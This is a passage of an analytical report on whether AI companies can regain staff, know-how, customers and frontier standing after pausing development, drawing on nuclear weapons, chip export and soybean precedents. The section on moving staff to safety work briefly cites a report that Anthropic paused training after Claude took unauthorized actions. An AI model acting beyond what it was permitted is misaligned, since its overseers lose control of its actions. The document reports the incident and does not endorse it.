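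Those were commercial decisions, but a safety pause could have a similar effect. If a company stops pretraining for a year, the pretraining specialists it will need most when it restarts have the most reason to leave. Safety researchers may be more inclined to stay. A company could keep nearly all its staff during a pause and still lose the few dozen people who know how to run its largest training jobs.

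### Amodei's claim that responsibility attracts staff

In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for a particular responsible practice. He says he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic's record fits this. It has a high retention and hiring ratio, and it was the most common destination for people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, taking 25% of them, compared with 21% for Meta and 14% for OpenAI. Fortune notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, but Coxon's resignation shows that it can also lose people who decide it isn't acting responsibly.

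But Amodei has an interest in the claim, because he runs the company and is asking Congress to slow its competitors too. New recruits also have a reason to tell their chief executive that they came for the company's principles. DeepMind staff told Nolan that some researchers moved because they wanted shares in Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies went public. And Anthropic earned most of its record while it was growing very fast, so the record is weak evidence of whether people would join or stay during a long slowdown.

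Anthropic's stock market listing will make this harder to judge. The company told investors in October that it was "highly dependent" on its founders, senior managers and key technical employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* reports that the listing was about to make many employees millionaires or even billionaires. Staff who can sell their shares have less reason to stay through a dull year. If many of them leave in 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the money or the slower pace was the reason.

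### What nobody wrote down

Skills can also disappear without any rival gaining them. The most vulnerable skills depend on tacit knowledge, which often stays unwritten because people can't put it into words. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't explain how they keep their balance. People usually pick up tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had excellent physics and powerful computer programs, but the programs simplified what happens in an explosion, so designers still needed judgment to know when to trust the predictions. They developed that judgment over years of designs and tests, and new designers learned it from older ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation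 stopped designing weapons, the skill could die out, and a country that wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it.

Part of their evidence was that copying had been slow. The Soviet Union took four years after the war to test a plutonium bomb, even though a spy had given it a detailed description of the American one. Britain had sent scientists to help build the American bomb, but still took more than five years to make its own after deciding to. Tacit knowledge can't explain all of the delay, since both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium with war-damaged economies.

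A clearer case is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead carried by American submarines. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

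The agency built a new plant, but the material it produced had problems. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) explains that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed, and that the modern process removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a full set of their notes would have left it out. Solving the problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008.

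The United States also stopped mass-producing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, in 1989, when it halted production at its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Los Alamos made a few dozen between 2007 and the early 2010s, but didn't finish the first production pit for a new warhead until October 2024. This is weaker evidence about skills, because the country had thousands of old pits and was in no hurry for much of that time. New buildings and safety rules also caused much of the delay.

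### Would AI know-how fade in the same way?

AI developers write down much of what they do. A training method is mostly code, and the same code on the same chips will work much the same next year as it does today. Companies also keep experiment records and model checkpoints. They are less likely to record why a researcher abandoned a promising idea, or which small changes in the loss suggest that a training run is about to fail.

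AI can have an equivalent of the Fogbank impurity. Suppose a bug in a company's data filter lets through a kind of text that makes its models better at mathematics, and nobody knows this. During a long pause, a new team rewrites the filter and removes the bug, and the next model is worse at mathematics. But the company still has the old code, so it can train small models with each filter and may find the cause within weeks, without building a new plant.

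The pauses have also been much shorter than the eleven years between the last production of Fogbank and the start of the refurbishment programme. A researcher who spends six weeks on other work forgets very little. After a year away, outdated skills would be a bigger problem than forgotten ones, because rivals would have moved on to new methods and chips.

AI also differs from the Fogbank case because researchers who leave a frontier company often keep practising at a competitor, whereas no other employer was using the Fogbank workers' particular skills. Three competitors hired 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. A company that slows down loses the skills of the researchers who leave, but it may later be able to hire them back, or hire colleagues they have trained. If every frontier company stopped its largest training runs for several years, nobody would be practising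 at that scale, and the nuclear comparison would fit much better.

AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which could make know-how easier or harder to recover after a slowdown. An AI agent can read all of a company's code and experiment records and explain them to a new employee, and unlike a senior researcher, it can't retire or leave for another company. But people may be getting less practice. According to *Human Resources Director*, Anthropic found that junior employees had fallen from 21% to 14% of its technical departments since early 2025, as AI agents worked more hours. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, juniors are the people who carry tacit knowledge forward.

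Whether know-how returns matters most for a restraint that limits the use of AI in AI research, because the company would have to fall back on human researchers who may have spent a year or two handing that work to agents. A company that wants to be able to do without the agents would need some of its people to keep running experiments themselves.

### Moving staff to safety work

A company can keep its people during a slowdown by giving them other work. Anthropic did this in stages, starting in April 2026, when it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as Fortune and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) report. It also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous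 work.

In late November, when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, it announced that it was moving more of the researchers who work on making its models more capable to safety or security work. According to Constantin, dozens had already switched in the preceding months, and more than 100 others were now joining them, including several of the company's most senior capability leads. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal, which should give the engineers a lot of work.

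Researchers transferred to other teams still work for the company, know its code and can return to their old teams within days of a decision to bring them back. Some will return knowing more about how training can go wrong. Transferring them costs little compared with other ways of keeping capacity ready. If 100 people each cost an assumed $1 million a year, the total is $100 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute in a single day, based on Josh You's estimate for the third quarter.

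Keeping people on the payroll doesn't guarantee that they will stay, though. By July 2026 DeepMind had reassigned most of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By August, 13 of the 29 had left the company, some of them before the reassignments. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic in June, and two of the others soon followed. To reassemble the team, DeepMind would have to recruit much of it from competitors.

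## Do customers and markets come back to a supplier that withdrew?

A supplier that returns to a market often regains only some of the customers it lost, because a rival has paid to enter in the meantime and has no reason to leave. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause is gone. It is a bigger risk for chip suppliers than for AI model suppliers, since customers can switch models fairly cheaply.

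### Why the rival stays

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), Avinash Dixit analysed a firm that can't recover the cost of entering a market if it leaves. Suppose a new chipmaker has to spend $400 on factories and software for each chip of annual capacity, plus $100 to make each chip. At 2.5% interest, the $400 has to earn $10 a year, so the chipmaker enters only if it can sell chips for more than $110. While a foreign supplier keeps the price at $105, the chipmaker stays out.

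Then the foreign supplier withdraws, the price rises to $160, and the chipmaker enters. When the foreign supplier returns, the price falls back to $105. The chipmaker can't recover its $400, but $105 still covers its running cost of $100, so it keeps producing.

If a newcomer expects the foreign supplier to return, its decision to enter depends on how long the price will stay high. Entering costs $400 per chip, and the newcomer earns $60 a year per chip at the high price and $5 at the low one. Allowing for interest, entering is worth about $357 if the foreign supplier stays away for three years and about $407 if it stays away for four, so a three-year absence is too short to justify entry. With a government subsidy of $100, a two-year absence would be just long enough. A short withdrawal with a believable end date may therefore attract no new rivals unless somebody subsidises them.

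Firms rarely know future prices, and Dixit showed that this makes them slower both to enter and to leave. In his main example, which has the same proportions as this one, the price typically moves by about 10% a year. The chipmaker then waits for a price of about $147 before it enters, and leaves only when the price falls below about $77. It will sell at a loss for a while, because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to spend the $400 again. To drive the chipmaker out, a returning supplier would have to charge far less than it did before it withdrew.

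Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman (1989) applied the idea to trade in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*. The dollar rose steeply in the early 1980s, and foreign companies paid to establish themselves in the United States. When the dollar fell again after 1985, imports stayed higher than many economists had expected. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, only a large shock has this lasting effect, because a small one doesn't make entry worth the cost.

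### Nvidia's lost share in China

Nvidia lost much of the Chinese market after the US government began restricting its exports in 2022. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts its share before the controls at about 95%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Later estimates from the brokerage Bernstein and the market researcher IDC sometimes differ.

| Period | Who made the estimate | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
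|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | Jensen Huang | About 95% | Not given |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 66% | Not given |
| 2025 | Bernstein, as reported in December 2025 | 54% | Not given |
| 2025 | Bernstein, as reported in June 2026 | About 40% | About 40% |
| 2025 | IDC | 55% | About 20% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | 34% | 28% |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | Bernstein | About 8% | About 50% |

Bernstein's figures for 2024 and its earlier estimate for 2025 come from TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Its later estimate for 2025 comes from ABC News. IDC's figures come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

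Huang gave a much lower figure in May 2026. While arguing against the controls, he said that Nvidia's share had "dropped to zero", according to Tech Newsday's *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero* (2026). He may have meant Nvidia's own current sales, while IDC may count chips that reached China by other routes. IDC did not specify which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300 chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

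By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, an increase equal to about half of Nvidia's decline. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers IDC tracks increased their shipments, including Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, which reached 7% of the market.

Counting chips doesn't measure computing power, though. In December 2025, Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee that the best American chips were around four times as capable as China's best (*Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls. Some analysts consider Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, but the H200 is well behind the chips Nvidia now sells outside China.

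### Was it Washington or Beijing?

The United States partly reopened the market in the winter of 2025–26. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A January rule let officials consider export licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

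Beijing then held the chips back. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). That is nearly as many chips as Nvidia shipped to the Chinese market in the first half of the year.

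Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2% of its data center revenue. It has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

So in 2026, Beijing limited H200 sales to China more tightly than Washington did. Washington still kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and in November it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) describes. Nvidia has never had the chance to return to China with its full range of chips.

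It is unclear whether US export controls caused Nvidia's original loss of the Chinese market. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the 2022 controls, and argues that there is little evidence of Chinese chips challenging American leadership. Chhabra thinks China means to buy American technology only until it can replace it. If so, Nvidia would have lost the market eventually, whatever Washington did.

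But if Huang's figure is roughly right, Nvidia still held about 95% of the market after years of those programmes. Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior chips while they could get better ones. The controls gave domestic chipmakers customers who had no alternative, and showed Beijing that foreign supplies could stop. The controls therefore probably caused most of Nvidia's early loss of market share, and Beijing's policy probably caused most of its failure to recover in 2026. These causes can't be fully separated, because Beijing's policy is partly a response to the controls. In the example's terms, the American controls raised the price to $160, and Beijing subsidised the $400 and is now keeping the price from falling back to $105.

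Most of Nvidia's Chinese customers would like to return. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in June, according to Rui Ma of the consultancy Tech Buzz China, quoted by the Associated Press. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that traders in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's banned chips. That is at least five times the American price, and up from $2 million two months earlier.

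Dixit's theory predicts that the rival keeps its customers by competing with the returning supplier. In China, the government is preventing much of that competition. But the longer it does so, the more software Chinese engineers will write for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If Beijing then let Nvidia back in, customers would have to pay to switch again.

### The soybean embargo of 1973

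American soybean farmers lost their dominance of the world market after a much shorter interruption. In June 1973, with food prices soaring, the Nixon administration banned soybean exports. It replaced the ban with a licensing system within days and removed the controls after about three months.

The United States supplied more than 90% of the world's soybean exports in 1970. Brazil exported about 0.3 million tonnes that year, 1.8 million in 1973 and 3.3 million in 1975, and it overtook the United States as the largest exporter in the 2012–13 season. Japan, which had bought nearly all its soybeans from American farmers, later helped finance soybean farming in the Cerrado, Brazil's inland savannah.

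Brazil's rise as a soybean supplier had causes other than the embargo, though people often cite it as a case of an embargo creating a rival. Brazil's harvest grew from about 1.5 million tonnes in 1970 to 5 million in 1973, and farmers had brought in the 1973 crop before the embargo began. The high prices that led to the embargo would have drawn in more farmers anyway. The Brazilian government offered cheap credit, and its agricultural research agency, Embrapa, developed soybeans that could grow in the tropics. Much later, China's demand for animal feed grew enormously. American export tonnage also kept growing through the 1970s, so the United States lost market share rather than sales.

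The embargo probably had its clearest effect on Japan. Three months of high prices would not have justified clearing new farmland on another continent, but fear of another embargo might have. Even when a supplier returns quickly, its customers may still pay extra for a second source. Beijing seems to be making the same calculation about chips.

### Switching between AI models

AI models are much easier to replace than chips. A company's software sends text over the internet to a supplier's address and gets text back, so an engineer can sometimes switch suppliers by changing the address, the account key and the name of the model. Some suppliers deliberately make this easier. DeepSeek, for example, accepts requests in Anthropic's format.

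Most of the cost of changing models comes after the switch. Staff have to check that the new model does the work as well as the old one, and rewrite the instructions they had tuned to the old one. They may also need to repeat security and legal reviews. A company whose agents work for hours inside its own systems has far more to test than one that uses a model to summarise emails.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, and switching suppliers costs $100,000. If its supplier withdraws, the company has to pay that to move, and it would have to pay it again to move back when the supplier returns. It would recover the second payment within a year only if the original supplier's model were worth at least $100,000 a year more to it than the new one. In a slow-moving market, the supplier might never have that much of an advantage. In AI, a much better model can appear every few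 months, so a supplier that paused only its releases may win customers back with its next model, while one that also paused training may not have a model good enough to do so.

Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026, which would be a good test of whether customers come back, but there seem to be no public figures on how they behaved. A useful measure would be how much companies that used Claude in May were spending with Anthropic in the autumn, compared with what they were spending with other AI suppliers. Total use of Fable afterwards would be less useful, because new customers could hide the loss of old ones. Some customers may have come back but kept a second supplier, as Japan did with soybeans.

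Anthropic voluntarily left part of the market in September 2025. It already barred use of its models in China, and it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities in China or another restricted region. Chhabra described Anthropic as the only frontier company to go this far. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

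Anthropic could repeal this rule in a day. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could presumably move to another American company, and customers that did so might return for a better model. Chinese officials might discourage customers that moved to Chinese models from returning, as they have discouraged buyers of H200s. Anthropic may not want these customers back, since it excluded them for national security reasons, but its competitors gain from the exclusion either way.

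The cost also grows with the market. Suppose the excluded customers would have spent $200 million a year in September 2025, and that their spending would have grown about fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute is rising. By December 2026 they would have been spending more than $1 billion a year.

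## Have AI developers that fell behind the frontier caught up?

Some large developers have caught up. Google had the top score on one widely used index three years after the release of ChatGPT put it behind, and Meta and xAI have come back from weak positions to within a few points of the leaders. The much smaller Inflection and Adept lost most of their staff to Microsoft and Amazon, respectively. Chinese developers have stayed several months behind American ones since 2023. Almost none of these companies fell behind because of restraint, so they are an imperfect guide for a company that plans to pause.

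### How to count a gap in months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, its Capabilities Index, using statistics that come from school exams. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the method treats each model as a student with an ability, A, and each benchmark as an exam with a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The model's chance of success is

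1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its chance of a correct answer is 50%. A steep slope means that the benchmark sharply separates models of similar ability. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. A model doesn't have to take every test. Scoring 50% on a hard benchmark gives it a higher ability estimate than scoring 50% on an easy one.

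The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simpler version without the slope. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

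To turn a lead in points into months, you look up when the leader had the follower's current score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5 from August 2025, so the American lead was about eight months. Often the follower's score falls between the scores of two of the leader's models, which gives a range. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scores about 155.5 on Epoch AI's scale by scaling01's estimate. That is between the scores of two models that OpenAI released in February and March, so the lead is 4.4 to 5.3 months.

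The catch-up time, unlike the lead, estimates how long a leader could pause before a rival matched it. The strongest American model that scaling01 considered was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at an estimated 161. If trends continued, Moonshot would reach that level about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch, and Chinese developers as a group would reach it after 11 months. Both times are longer than the lead because Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot about 14. The forecast is much less certain than the lead because it assumes that Moonshot keeps improving at the same speed.

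### What the scores leave out

Indexes mostly cover released models. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because American companies were holding back stronger models. A company that only delays its releases can therefore seem to lose ground even though its research is as far ahead as before.

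The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI got eight months using a set of tests fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. Developers can train a model towards a public test, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in its training data.

Easy tests also hide differences. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), this Chinese model scored 95.5% on a school mathematics competition, and GPT-5.5 scored 96.4%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. Stanford University researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance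 gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). None of these figures shows how long China would need to close the gap.

The people who run an index also change its tests. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, scored Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, after the company had replaced some of the tests, the gap was six points, according to scores reproduced by the newsletter The Code.

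Most scores also leave out how much compute a model needs to reach its answers, which limits how many copies a developer can run. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a six-month gap now represents more progress than it did in 2023.

### Google, Meta and xAI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had nothing comparable on the market. Google caught up almost three years later with Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 154 on Epoch AI's index against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead in December, when GPT-5.2 scored 152, although the margins of error overlap.

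Google then fell back, and by July 2026 scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index had it behind the leading Chinese developers. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described setbacks with Gemini and an exodus of senior researchers, including Google's chief scientist. By early December Google had recovered again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that its Gemini 4 Neon scored 62 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the recovery was uneven. On a hard test of engineering judgment in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks, another Gemini 4 model scored 16%, while Anthropic's best model scored 51%.

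Meta's low point was the disappointing launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. In September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below the leaders and between the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in June and July. That suggests Meta was two or three months behind. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind, and in December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost all of the top ten places.

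Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, so it started behind. It tried to catch up by using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about ten times as many operations to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month. Grok 3 scored 139 and Claude 142. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4, slightly above OpenAI's o3 but well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150 four weeks later.

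xAI, by then part of SpaceX, came close again in August 2026. Grok 4.6 was essentially level with OpenAI's best released model on the Artificial Analysis index and just behind Anthropic's. Musk predicted that the next version would "exceed all current models". On 10 November, according to International Business Times UK, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which was not yet out, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and gave Grok 5 two or three months to pass it. So xAI has reached the edge of the frontier at least twice in three years and has not stayed there.

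### Leaders that lost first place

OpenAI has also had to catch up. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) of SemiAnalysis thought that OpenAI's coding models stopped being world class by most measures when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They thought OpenAI returned to the frontier five months later, with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI's general index doesn't show this gap, since GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 both scored about 150, but many of the best-paying customers wanted coding ability.

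Anthropic moved up in the same months. Its score in November 2025 was four points below Gemini 3 Pro's, but by April 2026 its Mythos Preview was ahead of every released model. These reversals took about five months each, compared with Google's three years, and both companies had been close to the front throughout. Neither had stopped training as a precaution or had to rebuild anything.

### Inflection and Adept

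Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that it described as close to GPT-4, which was then a year old. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. That June, Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, which was building AI to operate other companies' software, along with much of his team. Both companies continued with fewer people, and neither went back to competing to build the strongest general model.

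Inflection's technical gap was probably no worse than Google's had been a year earlier, but Inflection lacked income. A company in that position has no other business to fund its next, more expensive model, so it has to persuade investors to pay for it while customers can already buy a better model elsewhere.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimates that the gap to the frontier has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Estimates for individual models in 2026 vary a lot, mostly because of the tests used. One, by the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, is based on judgment as well as test scores.

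| Date | Chinese model | Who made the estimate | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyberattack skills |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | thezvi | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

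By July, China had roughly caught up with the United States in some kinds of coding, but not in advanced mathematics or hacking. In mathematics, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the newest models at hacking. Some people still read the July results as the end of the American lead, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

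It is harder to establish how the gap is changing than how large it is. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put models with published weights six to ten months behind the frontier at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently. The best of these models are now mostly Chinese. CAISI thought in the spring that China was falling further behind, but The Decoder pointed out that the agency may have a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap.

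The gap between Chinese models and the frontier has probably widened since the summer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could be as long as nine months. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth on the revised Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. But it ranked fourth on the previous version, which had less real software engineering and fewer unpublished tests. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a weakness the old ones missed. If so, part of the gap already existed in July, and nobody can yet say how much of it is new.

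China's position has also been steadier than that of any one Chinese company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek was the best-known Chinese developer in early 2025, but by September 2026 its best model scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Moonshot's and Z.ai's scored 44. A country can recover through a company that had drawn little attention. A government that paused all its developers at once would lose that advantage.

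### How much do followers learn from leaders?

Developers behind the frontier learn from published papers, from models whose weights are public, and from distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A developer might send a rival's model a million programming problems, record how it works through each one, and train its own model on the records. The developer then benefits from the research behind those answers, which the rival has already paid for.

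Nobody has a reliable figure for how much this contributes. Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and in September it reported a larger campaign. As 祁 notes, the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all of this, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much better their models became.

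Speed of progress is indirect evidence of catching up. scaling01 finds that leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation, knowing which research directions work, or training aimed at the index's tests could explain that. The comparison also selects the two fastest Chinese developers, which makes the group look better than it is.

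mtslive argues in *America First* that if Chinese progress depends on American models, the United States could slow both countries by slowing itself, without a treaty. mtslive admits that this is speculation and would like somebody to measure what share of each foreign release derives from American models. The argument also works only for a whole country, because if one American company paused alone, followers could keep learning from the others.

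American companies are now trying harder to block distillation, which may show how much Chinese developers depended on it. If they relied on it heavily, they should fall further behind over the next year. But chip controls have tightened at the same time, and would have the same effect.

### What the recovered companies had in common

Google, Meta and xAI could lose money on AI for years because a profitable business or a very rich owner paid for it. They had enormous amounts of compute and widely used products in which to offer new models. They also acquired talent, Meta through Scale AI and its hiring drive, and SpaceX by agreeing to pay $60 billion for the coding company Cursor. Inflection and Adept had talented researchers and, for a while, plenty of cash, but no steady income and few customers.

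Those advantages don't guarantee that a developer will catch up. Microsoft and Amazon had all of them, and Microsoft also acquired Inflection's team and Amazon acquired Adept's, yet neither has joined the three companies at the top of the December ranking. Both could sell other companies' models, so they had less reason to catch up. xAI used ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and it didn't win the comparison either.

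Getting to within six months of the frontier seems to cost far less than passing it, at least while the leaders' methods spread. The Next Web reports private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. Yet the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, had a model about six months behind the frontier in June 2026. A company that paused and wanted only to remain a serious competitor would therefore need much less money than one that wanted to regain its lead.

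### Would a company recover from a deliberate pause?

The well-known cases make recovery look more likely than it is. Suppose 20 developers fall behind and four recover. If those four and two of the failures become well known, someone who counts only the well-known cases will find that four out of six recovered, rather than four out of 20. Nobody has a full list of AI developers that fell behind, so their recovery rate is unknown.

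These companies are also a poor comparison for restrained ones, because they fell behind for other reasons. Meta's model disappointed, xAI started late, and a competitor beat OpenAI at coding. They responded by spending more and working faster, which a company under restraint has chosen not to do or may not be allowed to do.

Google is the closest to an exception. It built a conversational model, LaMDA, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, but didn't release it to the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. Google continued its research and kept its chips and most of its staff, so its experience is evidence only about withholding a release. It recovered technically, but it had let OpenAI become the company that most people associated with chatbots.

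A former leader might do better than these companies did, since it already knows how to build a frontier model and would need to learn only what changed while it was away. It might also do worse, because Google and Meta kept buying compute while they were behind, while a company that had cancelled its data centers as part of its restraint would return without the compute it needed most.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the most direct evidence, though they were short. In July its best model was one point behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. It paused some training in August, and in September GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. That result is weak evidence about the pause's effect, because Astra had probably finished most of its training before the pause began. In early December, after its second pause, OpenAI was three points behind. The index had changed in between, and Anthropic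 was delaying releases of its own, so the gap may be unrelated to the pause.

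## How does the speed of AI progress change what can be recovered?

A developer that pauses for six weeks gives up more ability when AI is improving faster, because the frontier moves further in that time. Progress time measures a delay by how much AI improves during it, rather than by the calendar.

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, the frontier improves by a factor of 2^(m/d) during a delay of m months. The table gives this factor for a six-week delay, like the one to Anthropic's pretraining run, for a 24-month construction project, and for the four years that an average American grid connection takes.

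| Delay | If capability doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.15 times better | 1.27 times better |
| 24 months | 11 times better | 64 times better |
| 48 months | 116 times better | 4,096 times better |

At the faster pace, 24 months contain as much progress as 42 months did at the slower one.

These factors measure how far the frontier moves while the developer waits. The developer loses less than that, because it keeps improving its models with the chips it has. Suppose the missing data center would have doubled the developer's compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Without the data center, the developer works at 71% of the speed it would have had, so it loses about seven months of progress over 24 months. If capability doubles every seven months, its models end up half as capable as they would have been,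 and if it doubles every four months, less than a third as capable.

Better AI models can speed up some steps in a restart, such as testing a checkpoint or rewriting monitoring software, but they won't help a utility's crew build a substation much faster. As AI progress speeds up, the steps with fixed lead times account for a growing share of what a developer can't recover.

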